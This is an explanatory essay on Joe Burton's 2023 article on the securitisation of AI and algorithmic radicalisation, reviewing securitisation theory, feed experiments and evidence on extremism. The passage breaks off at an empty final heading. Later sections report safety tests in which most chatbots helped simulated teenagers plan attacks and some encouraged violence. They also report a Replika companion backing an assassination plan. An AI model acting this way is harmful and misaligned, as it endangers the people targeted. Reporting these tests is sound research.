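# Joe Burton's "Algorithmic Extremism?": AI, securitisation and political violence

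## The article and the theory of securitisation

Joe Burton's *Algorithmic extremism?* is an article published in volume 75 of the journal *Technology in Society* in November 2023. Its subtitle is "The securitization of artificial intelligence (AI) and its impact on radicalism ...". Burton was then Professor of International Security at Lancaster University in England.

Burton argues that AI and algorithms contribute to polarisation, radicalism and political violence, although governments often present AI as a tool for countering violent extremism. Burton also argues that securitisation has shaped how people design and use AI, and the harm it does. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, which then justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

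Someone could accept that video recommendations push some viewers towards extremism and still doubt that the language of national security has much to do with it. Of the two claims, the one about securitisation is less familiar, and it is hard to judge without knowing the theory behind it.

### Security as a speech act

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. Most writers on security had asked what threatens a country and how to protect it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked what happens when somebody in authority calls something a security problem. He borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, meaning an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver argues that when a state's representative says "security",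 the speaker moves a problem into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this into a method in their book *Security* (1998), where they describe securitisation as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025). The analyst starts with a securitising actor, usually a government or someone close to one, who says that something is about to destroy a thing people value. That thing, most often a state, is the referent object. The danger is an existential threat, and Wæver means "existential" literally, since a state that loses this contest stops existing as a sovereign unit and every other item on its agenda becomes irrelevant. The actor can therefore demand priority over everything else, and extraordinary measures such as secrecy or emergency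 powers. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, and until they accept, there is only a securitising move.

Wæver developed the idea from the case of Cold War Eastern Europe, where the securitising actors were the communist leaderships. They presented unrest at home, and almost any dealings between their societies and the West, as an existential threat. The referent object was the socialist state, which in practice included the elite that ran it. The extraordinary measures were repression and, at the extreme, help from what Wæver calls "friends with tanks", as in Prague in 1968. Wæver places the relevant audience inside the regime, so it was small. A call to restore order worked as long as the inner circle rallied to it, but this stopped happening in 1989. Dismal economies contributed, but the regimes had lacked legitimacy for a very long time without falling. Wæver argues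 that the new factor was the elites' loss of confidence in themselves, and that nobody wanted to take the lead and issue the call.

That account holds whether or not contact with the West really endangered the socialist state. (The leaderships had a point, since Western supporters of détente did hope to open those societies up.) An audience's acceptance is evidence that it was persuaded. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) state in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American documents on AI, that to securitise an issue is to portray it convincingly as a danger to survival, and that this does not imply that it is one. Since people can accept false alarms and dismiss real dangers, a researcher could document in detail how a government securitised AI without showing how dangerous AI is.

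The founding texts differ on how much has to happen before a securitising move counts as successful. In 1995 Wæver required only that elites declare something to be a security problem. The 1998 book required much more, including existential threats, emergency action and "breaking free of rules" (quoted in Floyd, *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*). Floyd reports that other scholars object to this requirement because governments in liberal democracies do not always adopt exceptional policies. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), falls between the two. It requires a shared understanding, within a political community, that makes a call for exceptional measures possible.

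A president's speech about AI as a mortal danger would count as securitisation under the 1995 wording, but under the 1998 wording it is only a move until somebody takes emergency action. The press release for Burton's article, Lancaster University's *AI should be better understood and managed*, explains securitisation as "presenting technology as an existential threat", which covers the attempt but leaves out the audience.

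Lene Hansen argues in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that some securitisations are so deeply embedded in institutions that nobody needs to argue for them any more. Politicians may also choose mild words while officials go on treating people as a danger. Hansen's example is a politician who says that immigrants are "better helped in their own environments" while border control stays as harsh as before. This seems right, but it makes the theory easier to apply than to refute. An analyst who may count alarming speeches as evidence of securitisation, and their absence as a sign that it was established earlier, will rarely fail to find it. The sensible check is to require the analyst to identify the earlier moment when an audience gave its approval.

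### Desecuritisation, and the case for emergencies

Wæver generally wanted people to treat fewer things as security problems. Desecuritisation means moving an issue back, in the 1998 book's phrase, "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics.

Part of the reason is that leaders who can declare an emergency can use the declaration for their own ends. Wæver compares opposing them to playing against someone who may change the rules at any time. He also points out that "security" means there is a threat and a response to it, while "insecurity" means there is a threat and no response. Where there is no threat, neither word comes up. Norwegians, for example, don't think about whether they are secure against a Swedish invasion. On this view it makes no sense to keep adding security, because the best condition is one in which the subject never arises.

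Wæver also thought that the security frame suits some problems badly. Security thinking grew out of contests between states, each trying to impose its will on the other. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, so there is no hostile will to resist, and calling it a security issue tends to leave it to the state, which is used to thinking in terms of defence. Hansen adds that securitisation is hard to reverse because it lets officials withhold information. A public that has accepted an emergency may therefore never learn the facts that would have changed its mind.

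The obvious objection is that some threats are real and ordinary bargaining is too slow for them. Buzan made a version of this argument about the environment, saying that the dangers may be enormous and that the word "security" mobilises people as few others do. Wæver conceded the general point. Hansen quotes a passage to the effect that responsible people will sometimes have to securitise "in order to block the worst".

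Theorists still disagree about whether anyone can identify those cases in advance. Wæver thought not. In Hansen's account of his position, neither objective facts about a threat nor universal principles can settle the matter, so each case calls for a political choice for which somebody must answer. Just securitisation theory, which Rita Floyd modelled on just war theory, takes the opposite view. According to a *Symposium introduction* to the theory, the rule-breaking can be justified only if the threat is real and emergency treatment has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. In *Emergency Politics*, Floyd asks instead when a state has a duty to declare an emergency, given that no state has the resources to do so for every danger it identifies.

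Floyd's side has the stronger argument when the charge is that securitisation did harm. A critic who makes that charge has to show that the issue left ordinary politics and also say what ordinary politics would have achieved. That requires some estimate of how large the danger was, which the original Copenhagen theory is not designed to provide.

### Threats to humanity, and risks

Two later additions to the theory bear on AI. The early work dealt mostly with states and similar groups that cast one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver, in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), recall that this was because such groups easily see each other as enemies, while anyone who speaks for individuals or for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They argue that the theory had overlooked what they call macrosecuritisation, which lies between the level of states and that of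 the whole world. This is securitisation on a global scale, typically with humanity as the referent object, and it gathers many smaller securitisations around one central danger. During the Cold War, for example, a regime's case against its own dissidents was more persuasive because it fitted into the larger story about East and West.

The two scales can conflict. When the referent object is a nation, the natural response to a powerful technology is to get ahead of rivals, but protecting humanity requires working with them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that competition between states can wreck the coordination that a global danger requires. Humanity also has no government that could accept the securitising claim on its behalf or carry out the measures.

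The other addition separates threats from risks. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that threat-based security deals with direct causes of harm, whereas risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible and favours long-term precaution. In a threat-based response to river flooding, for example, leaders take powers to clear whole districts, announcing that the water is about to destroy the city. In a risk-based response, engineers spend decades modelling the rainfall, mapping the vulnerable streets and adding safety margins. In ordinary politics, the council bargains over how to divide the same money between a flood wall and a new school.

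In practice, governments mix these approaches. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, studied climate policy in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found risk-based securitisation that passed for business as usual. The boundary between the risk approach and emergency politics is also blurred. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, use the COVID-19 lockdowns to illustrate the risk approach, arguing that authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate, but many people who lived through a lockdown would have called it an emergency measure.

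Corry argues that risk politics is not a kind of securitisation, while Rhinard and colleagues treat it as one. The disagreement affects how much Burton's claim covers. A warning that a hostile power will use AI to overwhelm the country is threat-based under either view. A rule that developers must test their systems before release is risk-based. If such a rule counts as securitisation, so does almost any regulation of AI on safety grounds.

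The risk-based approach can also do harm. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) studied adaptation to flooding and other water hazards in four Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian cities. They found that in all four, the approach turned political questions into matters of technical management. They warn that officials who see danger everywhere, all the time, may gain wide control over the population with little public debate.

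### Radicalisation, polarisation and political violence

Burton's other claim uses familiar terms that are easy to confuse. Radicalisation is the gradual process by which a person comes to see political violence as justified, and sometimes to commit it. Burton's title uses "radicalism", which can also mean just holding views far from the mainstream, and many radicals in this sense are pacifists. Polarisation is the distance between the opposing camps in a population. The camps may differ in what they want from government, or they may dislike and distrust each other, which is called affective polarisation. People can loathe the other party while agreeing with it about most policies. Political violence is an act that harms people or property, or attempts to, for a political purpose.

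Researchers may measure affective polarisation by asking survey respondents how warmly they feel towards the other side. A drop of a few points shows that people like their opponents less. Most people who dislike their opponents never come to think it right to attack them, and few of those who do think so ever act.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform changes what it recommends to 20,000 volunteers, that one in a hundred of them comes to see political violence as justified, and that one in a thousand of those eventually commits an attack. The experiment would produce 200 radicalised people and, on average, 0.2 attacks. A researcher who counted attacks would most likely find none and might conclude that the change was safe, even though the same change across 100 million users would produce a thousand attacks on average.

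Studies that start from an act of violence have a different weakness. An attacker's viewing history can show which videos that person watched, but it leaves out everyone who watched the same videos and hurt nobody.

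## Burton's argument and its reception

Burton presents the article as the other side of a debate that usually concerns software for catching extremists. The account below is based on the article's abstract, Lancaster University's summary and an essay Burton wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, rather than on the article's full text. The essay coincided with the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

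### From fear of machines to social harm

Burton begins with AI's links to polarisation and violence. One leading example is the 2016 American presidential election, in which Russia interfered. It was followed by the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used the data of millions of Facebook users to target voters. According to Lancaster University, Burton argues that these events showed how somebody can combine AI with large stores of personal data to encourage radical beliefs and manipulate identity groups. This is a fairly modest claim about what is possible, and it does not depend on whether the firm's methods worked.

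Burton then asks how AI became a security matter, and gives popular culture a large part in his answer. He credits the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system starts a nuclear war and tries to exterminate humanity, with doing more than anything else to shape public awareness of AI. Burton argues that distrust of machines, and their association with nuclear, biological and genetic dangers, helped make governments and security agencies want to influence the technology "to mitigate risk and (in some cases) to harness its positive potentiality".

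The essay in The Conversation adds that American intelligence agencies became interested in AI during the Cold War for surveillance, nuclear defence and the automated interrogation of spies. Automated systems from the war on terror later contributed to the development of armed drones. Burton considers the drones now flying in Ukraine capable of full autonomy, including recognising targets. He notes that a campaign at the UN and elsewhere to ban "killer robots" has not slowed their development.

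Governments also used AI against their own populations as they came to see terrorism and other domestic dangers as growing. Burton's most extreme example is China, where facial recognition, social media algorithms and internet censorship form part of the oppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He also criticises Western surveillance. In 2013 the public learned that the American government had built automated tools to collect and sift records of people's internet use, ostensibly to fight terrorism, and that Britain reportedly had access to them. During the pandemic many people welcomed AI as a way to trace the virus, but it also raised worries about privacy and human rights.

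Burton next turns to the technology itself and finds problems in AI's design, data, use and outcomes. Predictive policing, which the article mentions, shows how such problems can build on one another. Suppose that two districts each see 100 drug offences a year, but police have always patrolled one twice as heavily, so they record 60 offences there and 30 in the other. Software trained on these records will recommend twice as many patrols for the first district. Police will again record twice as many offences there, and the forecast will look accurate. Burton is concerned that the more heavily patrolled districts are often home to ethnic minorities.

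Software for countering extremism can go wrong in a similar way. In a report on online extremism for the research project OppAttune, Askanius and co-authors (2025) describe studies in which automated moderation systems were more likely to misjudge a message as toxic if it contained markers of a minority identity or particular dialects, whatever the context.

Burton concludes that scholars and officials should rethink AI-enabled security and pay more attention to its human, social and psychological effects. He asks researchers to stop treating AI as politically neutral, and argues that AI's role in struggles between states should not override concern for its effects on societies. Burton is blunter in the essay, where he warns that governments could use the idea that AI endangers human survival as a pretext for seizing power, and asks them to leave the politics of fear out of AI governance.

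### Does the causal chain hold?

In Burton's account of securitisation, people's fear of intelligent machines makes governments and security agencies want to steer the technology. They steer it towards surveillance, war and propaganda, and Burton argues that these uses oppress people, divide them and push some of them towards violence.

The step from fear to state involvement has some support. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that the stories policymakers tell themselves about AI determine what they regulate and what they leave alone. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, gives the example of China, where ChatGPT's success raised fears about falling behind the United States and about the security of the regime and its official ideology. The government responded with a series of rules on generative AI, meant to preserve stability at home.

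The Cold War fits less well, because the agencies that wanted AI for nuclear defence and for interrogating spies were afraid of the Soviet Union. *The Terminator* was not released until 1984, nearly four decades into the conflict. One of Boine's examples of a powerful story, the launch of Sputnik, is also about a rival getting ahead. Burton could answer that the Cold War was a macrosecuritisation, so an agency could justify research on almost anything, including thinking machines, as part of the contest. That would make securitisation important to the history of AI, but the danger people had accepted was the Soviet Union rather than AI.

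Burton argues more convincingly that security agencies shaped how people use AI. Armed drones and the surveillance cameras in Xinjiang exist because states wanted them. But his claim is harder to apply to systems that governments neither commissioned nor ran. Social media companies built their recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees, to hold attention and sell advertising. Askanius and co-authors put much of the blame for online extremism on these incentives, since divisive material drives engagement and companies have little economic reason to limit it. Companies could respond to these incentives without anyone describing AI as a mortal danger. Cambridge Analytica was also a private firm with paying clients.

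Burton's essay in The Conversation provides the basis for a good reply to this. He notes that Western governments keep hearing that strict regulation would let authoritarian states take the lead in AI. A government that accepts this may leave companies free to rush out products that harm its own citizens. Security talk would then do damage by preventing regulation, even where no security agency had a role in designing the products. This is plausible, and a researcher could check it by looking for a rule that a government weakened or dropped for this reason.

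The last step, from use to harm, is clear in Xinjiang. The harm there is repression, though, while Burton's title refers to radicalism and political violence by people outside the state. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) proposes a mechanism that could connect the two. An algorithm that refuses someone's benefits claim may have been designed months earlier by people who did not know the claimant existed. Veilleux-Lepage calls this an accountability gap, and argues that people who cannot find out who harmed them may turn on a visible target, such as an executive, a local politician or a data centre. Predictive policing and facial recognition by police and intelligence agencies may add to the anger. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges not having tested this theory on a representative set of cases.

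The examples that best support Burton's claim about securitisation concern war and repression, while the best-known example of polarisation comes from an industry where the profit motive explains most of what happened. Burton needs an example of one system that shows both securitisation and polarisation, and the published summaries do not contain one.

### AI as the threat and AI as the remedy

Part of the difficulty is that "the securitisation of AI" can mean two things. It can mean presenting AI as an existential threat, as *The Terminator* does, or including AI among the measures against some other threat, as officials did in Xinjiang, in the American data collection of 2013 and in pandemic tracking. A government that regards AI as the danger should want less of it, or at least tighter control, while one that regards it as protection should want more.

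Burton's warning that governments could use fear of AI as an excuse to grab power was still a forecast in 2023. His examples show that governments abuse AI when they feel threatened, but in most of them officials pointed to terrorism or crime, and in none did a government use fear of AI itself as the excuse.

When a government fears a rival's AI, the two meanings apply at once. Burton quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whichever country leads in AI will rule the world. Anyone who believes this has reason to fear the technology in foreign hands and to want it quickly at home. 杜 (2019), in *對抗或對話* ("Confrontation or dialogue"), had already applied the idea of securitisation to such a rivalry. In that account, Washington told its allies that China's pursuit of key technologies endangered their security as well as America's, to win their cooperation against it. The speaker and the audience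 are easy to identify, and the danger lies in who holds the technology.

Burton's article can be compared more fully with *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021), which appeared two years earlier. Zeng concludes from official Chinese statements that the central government is securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's concern for its own security and tension with other great powers make these audiences receptive.

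Zeng's version is easier to test than Burton's because Zeng specifies an actor, several audiences and a purpose. Zeng considers the security language helpful in convincing people inside China, but warns that it could push the country towards an inward-looking technological nationalism and damage the AI industry it was supposed to build. China's AI strategy has since had considerable success, so the damage has probably been smaller than Zeng feared. Burton asks about a different harm, to the people whom the technology watches, sorts and provokes. Zeng's method would suit that question well. A researcher would pick one government and one system, find the statement that presented AI as a matter of survival, show who accepted it, and then look for changes in the system's design.

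### The Terminator as evidence

A film cannot securitise AI in the literal sense of the term, because James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had no emergency powers to ask for, and people did not agree to anything by buying tickets.

A weaker claim is enough for Burton's argument. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use the term "facilitating conditions" for circumstances that make an audience readier to accept a securitising claim, and a generation that grew up with murderous robots on screen might well be readier to believe an official who warns of them. But the films count as evidence for this claim only if someone can identify an official who gave such a warning and was more readily believed because of them.

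In the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, American officials seem to have found films like *The Terminator* a nuisance. In an April 2020 paper, republished by New Paradigms Forum as *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Christopher Ford, then a senior official at the State Department, complained that endless *Terminator* tropes hampered policy debates, and linked them to activists worried about the weapons. He had reason to complain, since other researchers report that killer robots on screen incline many people to oppose AI weapons.

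In the second Terminator film, however, released in 1991, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy from a more advanced machine. Researchers compared the first two films with the written statements that the United States made in UN talks between 2014 and 2022, and found similarly hopeful stories about what they call "machine guardians". The American statements presented autonomous weapons as a way to shield people from physical harm, carry out the decisions of human commanders and use force with superhuman accuracy. The researchers conclude that both supporters and opponents of regulating these weapons can use the franchise to make their case.

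This evidence counts against the first step of Burton's argument. Fear of machines helped the campaigners who wanted states to hold back, while the state with the largest military budget justified its position by offering reassurance. A defender of Burton could reply that a guardian is worth building only if there is a threat, so the hopeful story still gives security as the reason for developing AI. That is fair, but the story again presents AI as the remedy.

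### Does Burton securitise AI too?

Lancaster University's release describes AI's contribution to polarisation and violence as "posing a threat to national security". The phrase is awkward given Burton's warnings against the politics of fear, because it seems to describe AI in the way he criticises others for describing it.

In Burton's defence, he asks for research into AI's divisive effects at every stage of development and use, not for emergency powers. In The Conversation he also calls for sustained investment in the means to test and verify AI systems, which he says national authorities lack. In Corry's terms, these proposals are risk politics. Burton also wants security policy to protect people and societies as well as states, though the term "national security" rather obscures this.

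Wæver worried that labelling the environment a security issue hands the problem to the state, and that worry still applies to Burton's argument about AI. Burton suggests that the real threat may come from governments, yet he gives national authorities the job of testing AI. These positions are compatible if the testers work under ordinary law, publish their findings and answer to the courts, but Burton does not set these conditions. A fully desecuritised version of the argument would drop the vocabulary of security and treat divisive algorithms as a problem for media law or consumer protection.

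### How others have used the article

News outlets covered the article in December 2023, mostly by repeating the university's press release. ANA, an Iranian news agency, reproduced the opening almost word for word in *New Research Warns* (2023), and SciTechDaily ran Burton's closing quotations later that month. In India, Millennium Post's *AI risks need to be better understood and managed, warns researcher* put the phrase about a threat to national security directly under the headline, presenting Burton as another expert warning that AI endangers the nation.

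Specialists in extremism have also taken more interest in the harm AI can do than in securitisation theory. VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, lists Burton's article in its library with a summary that calls securitisation "a missing link" in understanding how AI came to do harm, but tags the entry only "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and "Racism". Askanius and co-authors cite the article for the claim that AI can intensify extremism as well as help to counter it, and quote its line on Cambridge Analytica and the power of AI "to divide societies". Their passages on Burton do not mention securitisation.

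Some scholars who study the securitisation of AI do not cite Burton's article. They include Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, as well as Martini, who proposed a research agenda in the same area in 2025. Veilleux-Lepage does not cite it either, although he argues, much as Burton does, that AI is more than a tool used by terrorists or the police. He also gives a similar warning, that governments which securitise opposition to AI will probably make violence more likely.

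*How Algorithms Promote Self-Radicalization* (Shin and Jitkajornwanich, 2024), an audit of TikTok, comes closest to Burton's wording. Its abstract, like his, describes algorithms as contributors to radicalism, polarisation and violence rather than simple tools. It then closely follows his sentence about securitisation, but says that processes of "personalization" have been "instrumental" in AI's design, use and harmful outcomes. The change suits TikTok, which would tailor its videos to each user whether or not anyone thought of AI as a threat.

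## Do algorithms and chatbots drive radicalisation and violence?

Burton's first claim is that AI and algorithms contribute to polarisation, radicalism and political violence. Researchers can test this claim without taking a view on securitisation. Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument for it in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, which combines older theories of radicalisation with research on feeds and chatbots. They describe four stages that could lead someone from first seeing extreme material to carrying out an attack.

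### From the feed to the attack

In the exposure stage, a person comes across extreme material, or milder material that leads towards it, often without looking for either. Recommender systems favour posts that hold attention, and people pay more attention to threats and insults than to pleasant news. Suppose a man who has just lost his job pauses over an angry video about immigrants. The software counts the pause as interest and shows him similar videos. By the tenth video, the claims are familiar, and people tend to like familiar things and believe statements they have heard before.

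During reinforcement, the platform also suggests groups to join and accounts to follow. The man sees hundreds of people who agree with him and hardly anyone who objects, so he mistakes a fringe opinion for a common one. In 2016 Facebook's own researchers found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from the site's recommendations. Kunst and colleagues point out that some of these people might have searched for the groups anyway, and nobody knows how many.

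During group integration, membership becomes part of a person's identity, so that they take a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. Chatbots could replace some of the human company at this stage. A young man in Britain exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he created on the app Replika, and its replies encouraged his plan to assassinate a public figure. A human accomplice might have become frightened or had moral doubts, but Replika's makers advertise a companion that is "always on your side".

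Violent action usually needs a trigger as well, such as an attack on the group, a leader's call to act or a personal crisis. Researchers' knowledge of these triggers comes from studying offline radicalisation.

Kunst and colleagues call their model "a hypothetical guide, not a deterministic causal chain". People can skip stages, go back or leave. There is good evidence that like-minded users cluster together and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. The evidence is mixed on whether recommendations lead people to ever more extreme content, and swarms of AI accounts that fake a consensus are still mostly a prediction. Very few studies have combined records of what people did online with detailed measures of their psychological vulnerability. Several steps in the model therefore have support, but the full sequence has hardly been tested.

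### The sceptical case

In their review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, Metzler and Garcia (2023) conclude that algorithms mostly reinforce what people already do. Online echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who agree with them, appear to be smaller than offline ones. On Facebook in 2014, users' own social networks affected what they saw much more than the algorithm did. On YouTube, most people who watched far-right videos reached them from outside the site, and such videos were no more common late in a viewing session, when recommendations matter most, than early on. Metzler and Garcia suggest that these viewers wanted far-right content and could find few moderate conservative alternatives.

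Smaller echo chambers do not necessarily reduce polarisation. In one experiment on Twitter, people who saw posts by the other party's opinion leaders became more polarised.

Studies of YouTube may disagree partly because they were done at different times. An early audit found that recommendations often led from milder far-right channels to more extreme ones. YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, and a later experiment with bots that imitated viewers found that recommendations did not, on average, push viewers toward more extreme videos, and even moderated what some of them watched. On TikTok, audits have found that watching a handful of far-right videos quickly fills a feed with more of them. However, these audits measure only what an app shows, so they cannot establish what a person would come to believe.

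In *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict*, Lavie-Driver and van der Linden (2025) cite Burton's article and argue that social media can both create extremist sympathies and strengthen existing ones. They describe an analysis of survey data from some 6,000 people in Arab countries, which found that those who used the internet for political news were more likely to support Islamic State. But they accept that people who already sympathised with the group may have sought out material that agreed with them.

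According to Metzler and Garcia, only 1 in 100,000 YouTube users who started with moderate content later moved to far-right content, and watching a far-right video is very different from attacking someone. Kunst and colleagues argue that violence is an extreme outcome for a vulnerable few, so a study of average users can easily miss it. They are right that averages can hide such cases, but this makes their model hard to refute, because any study that finds no average effect is compatible with it. Testing the model requires evidence about the vulnerable few, including those who never hurt anyone.

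### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can separate the effects of an algorithm from users' own choices about what to look for, because researchers decide at random whose feed to change. In the best-known experiments, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

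Many people took this as good news about algorithms, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested another possible explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study of X, formerly Twitter. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it had no measurable effect.

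The reason seems to be that the algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, whom they then followed. People who later switched to the chronological feed would still see those activists' posts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss an effect the algorithm had years earlier. The finding rests on the roughly 1,200 participants who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that the effects were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks.

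Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The users who moved right became more concerned about inflation, immigration and crime, and more critical of the investigations into Donald Trump. Persuasion of this kind has political consequences, but it is not what Burton means by radicalism.

A more direct approach is to change how much hostile content people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension for one week moved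 flagged posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. This is good evidence that what a feed contains affects how people feel about their opponents. It also suggests a limit to how much removing such posts can improve those feelings. The extension removed about nine-tenths of the flagged posts from the first group's feeds for a week, which produced the gain of about two degrees, and a platform could hardly remove many more.

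*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these experiments. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal rankings or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives, for example, favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, while another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

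This experiment also came closest to studying violence, because it asked participants whether they supported violence against political opponents. The new rankings had no significant effect on their answers. One possible reason is that dislike and violence are less closely connected than Burton's title implies. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarisation makes people support political violence.

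Algorithms may well affect polarisation more than these experiments suggest. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, and experiments on individual users cannot measure that effect.

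An experiment of this kind also cannot reproduce a crisis. During the riots that followed the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England, false claims about Muslims reached tens of millions of people on X before verified information could spread. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation that blamed a ranking system that favours outrage and paying subscribers. Cases like this probably support Burton's argument best, because a mob needs many people to believe the same thing on the same evening, and a feed can bring that about. But nobody knows how large the riots would have been if X had ranked posts differently.

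The word "contribute" in Burton's claim is fair for polarisation, where the measured effects are real but small. Experiments have so far found no effect on violence, but most did not test for one.

### Cambridge Analytica and targeted persuasion

Cambridge Analytica, one of Burton's leading examples, is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, investigated the political use of personal data for about three years and reported to Parliament on the firm in October 2020. The Commissioner found that the firm had relied mainly on widely available techniques, that it had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that its own staff doubted the reliability of its work. The inquiry concerned the handling of data, so it did not measure whether the firm's advertisements changed anyone's vote, but the firm's own marketing contributed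 a lot to the belief that they did.

Researchers still disagree about how much Russia's fake American accounts achieved in 2016. But Burton's point was about what someone could do with AI and personal data, and the evidence for that has grown stronger. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden cite studies in which propaganda written by language models was often at least as persuasive as propaganda written by people. They also cite an estimate that messages tailored to individuals could persuade between 2,500 and 11,000 of every 100,000 people targeted, which could decide a close election. The estimate does not cover radicalisation, which is much harder than winning a vote.

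### Extremist text and helpful chatbots

Burton also attributed some of AI's problems to its data, and Nikolaev and Mattheis have since measured one of them in *Beyond the pale* (August 2026). They took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of English text for training language models. Much of Dolma comes from copies of the web that other developers also use. Language models searched the sample for extremist speech, another model rechecked the flagged texts, and Mattheis, a specialist in the subject, closely read 30 of those that remained. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech, and others were harmless, such as news reports about terrorism.

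From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 1 document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. Dolma has around 5 billion documents, not counting computer code, so the full collection would contain about 2.5 million such documents, and hundreds of thousands even if the estimate were ten times too high. They consider the estimate a lower bound because they could not check what the models had missed. Its weakness is that it depends on one person's reading of 30 texts. It also covers only the data used to train a model, and developers train their models further to stop them from producing such material.

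In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether ten popular chatbots would help users plan violence. The test accounts posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Character.AI's replies actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

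Those models are now a year old, but newer tests have also gone badly. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. In November 2026, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for the American Congress, had tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

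Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker and acted as a trusted confidant. OpenAI had banned the attacker for breaking its rules but had not told the police because it did not judge the danger imminent enough. The attacker opened a second account.

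Most of this concerns people who already want to hurt someone, or testers pretending to. A chatbot that helps them makes violence easier, which is a serious failing, but Burton's claim about radicalism is that AI helps to produce such people. There is less evidence on that, and it is mixed. Kunst and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that kept agreeing with people made their attitudes more extreme, and others in which talking to a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories. The effect probably depends on whether the developer built the chatbot to agree with users or argue with them.

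The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has more recently tested how 11 chatbots respond to someone who brings them a grievance. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, calls this question underexplored. It is much closer to Burton's question than whether a chatbot will help with a violent plan.

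### Profit as a rival explanation

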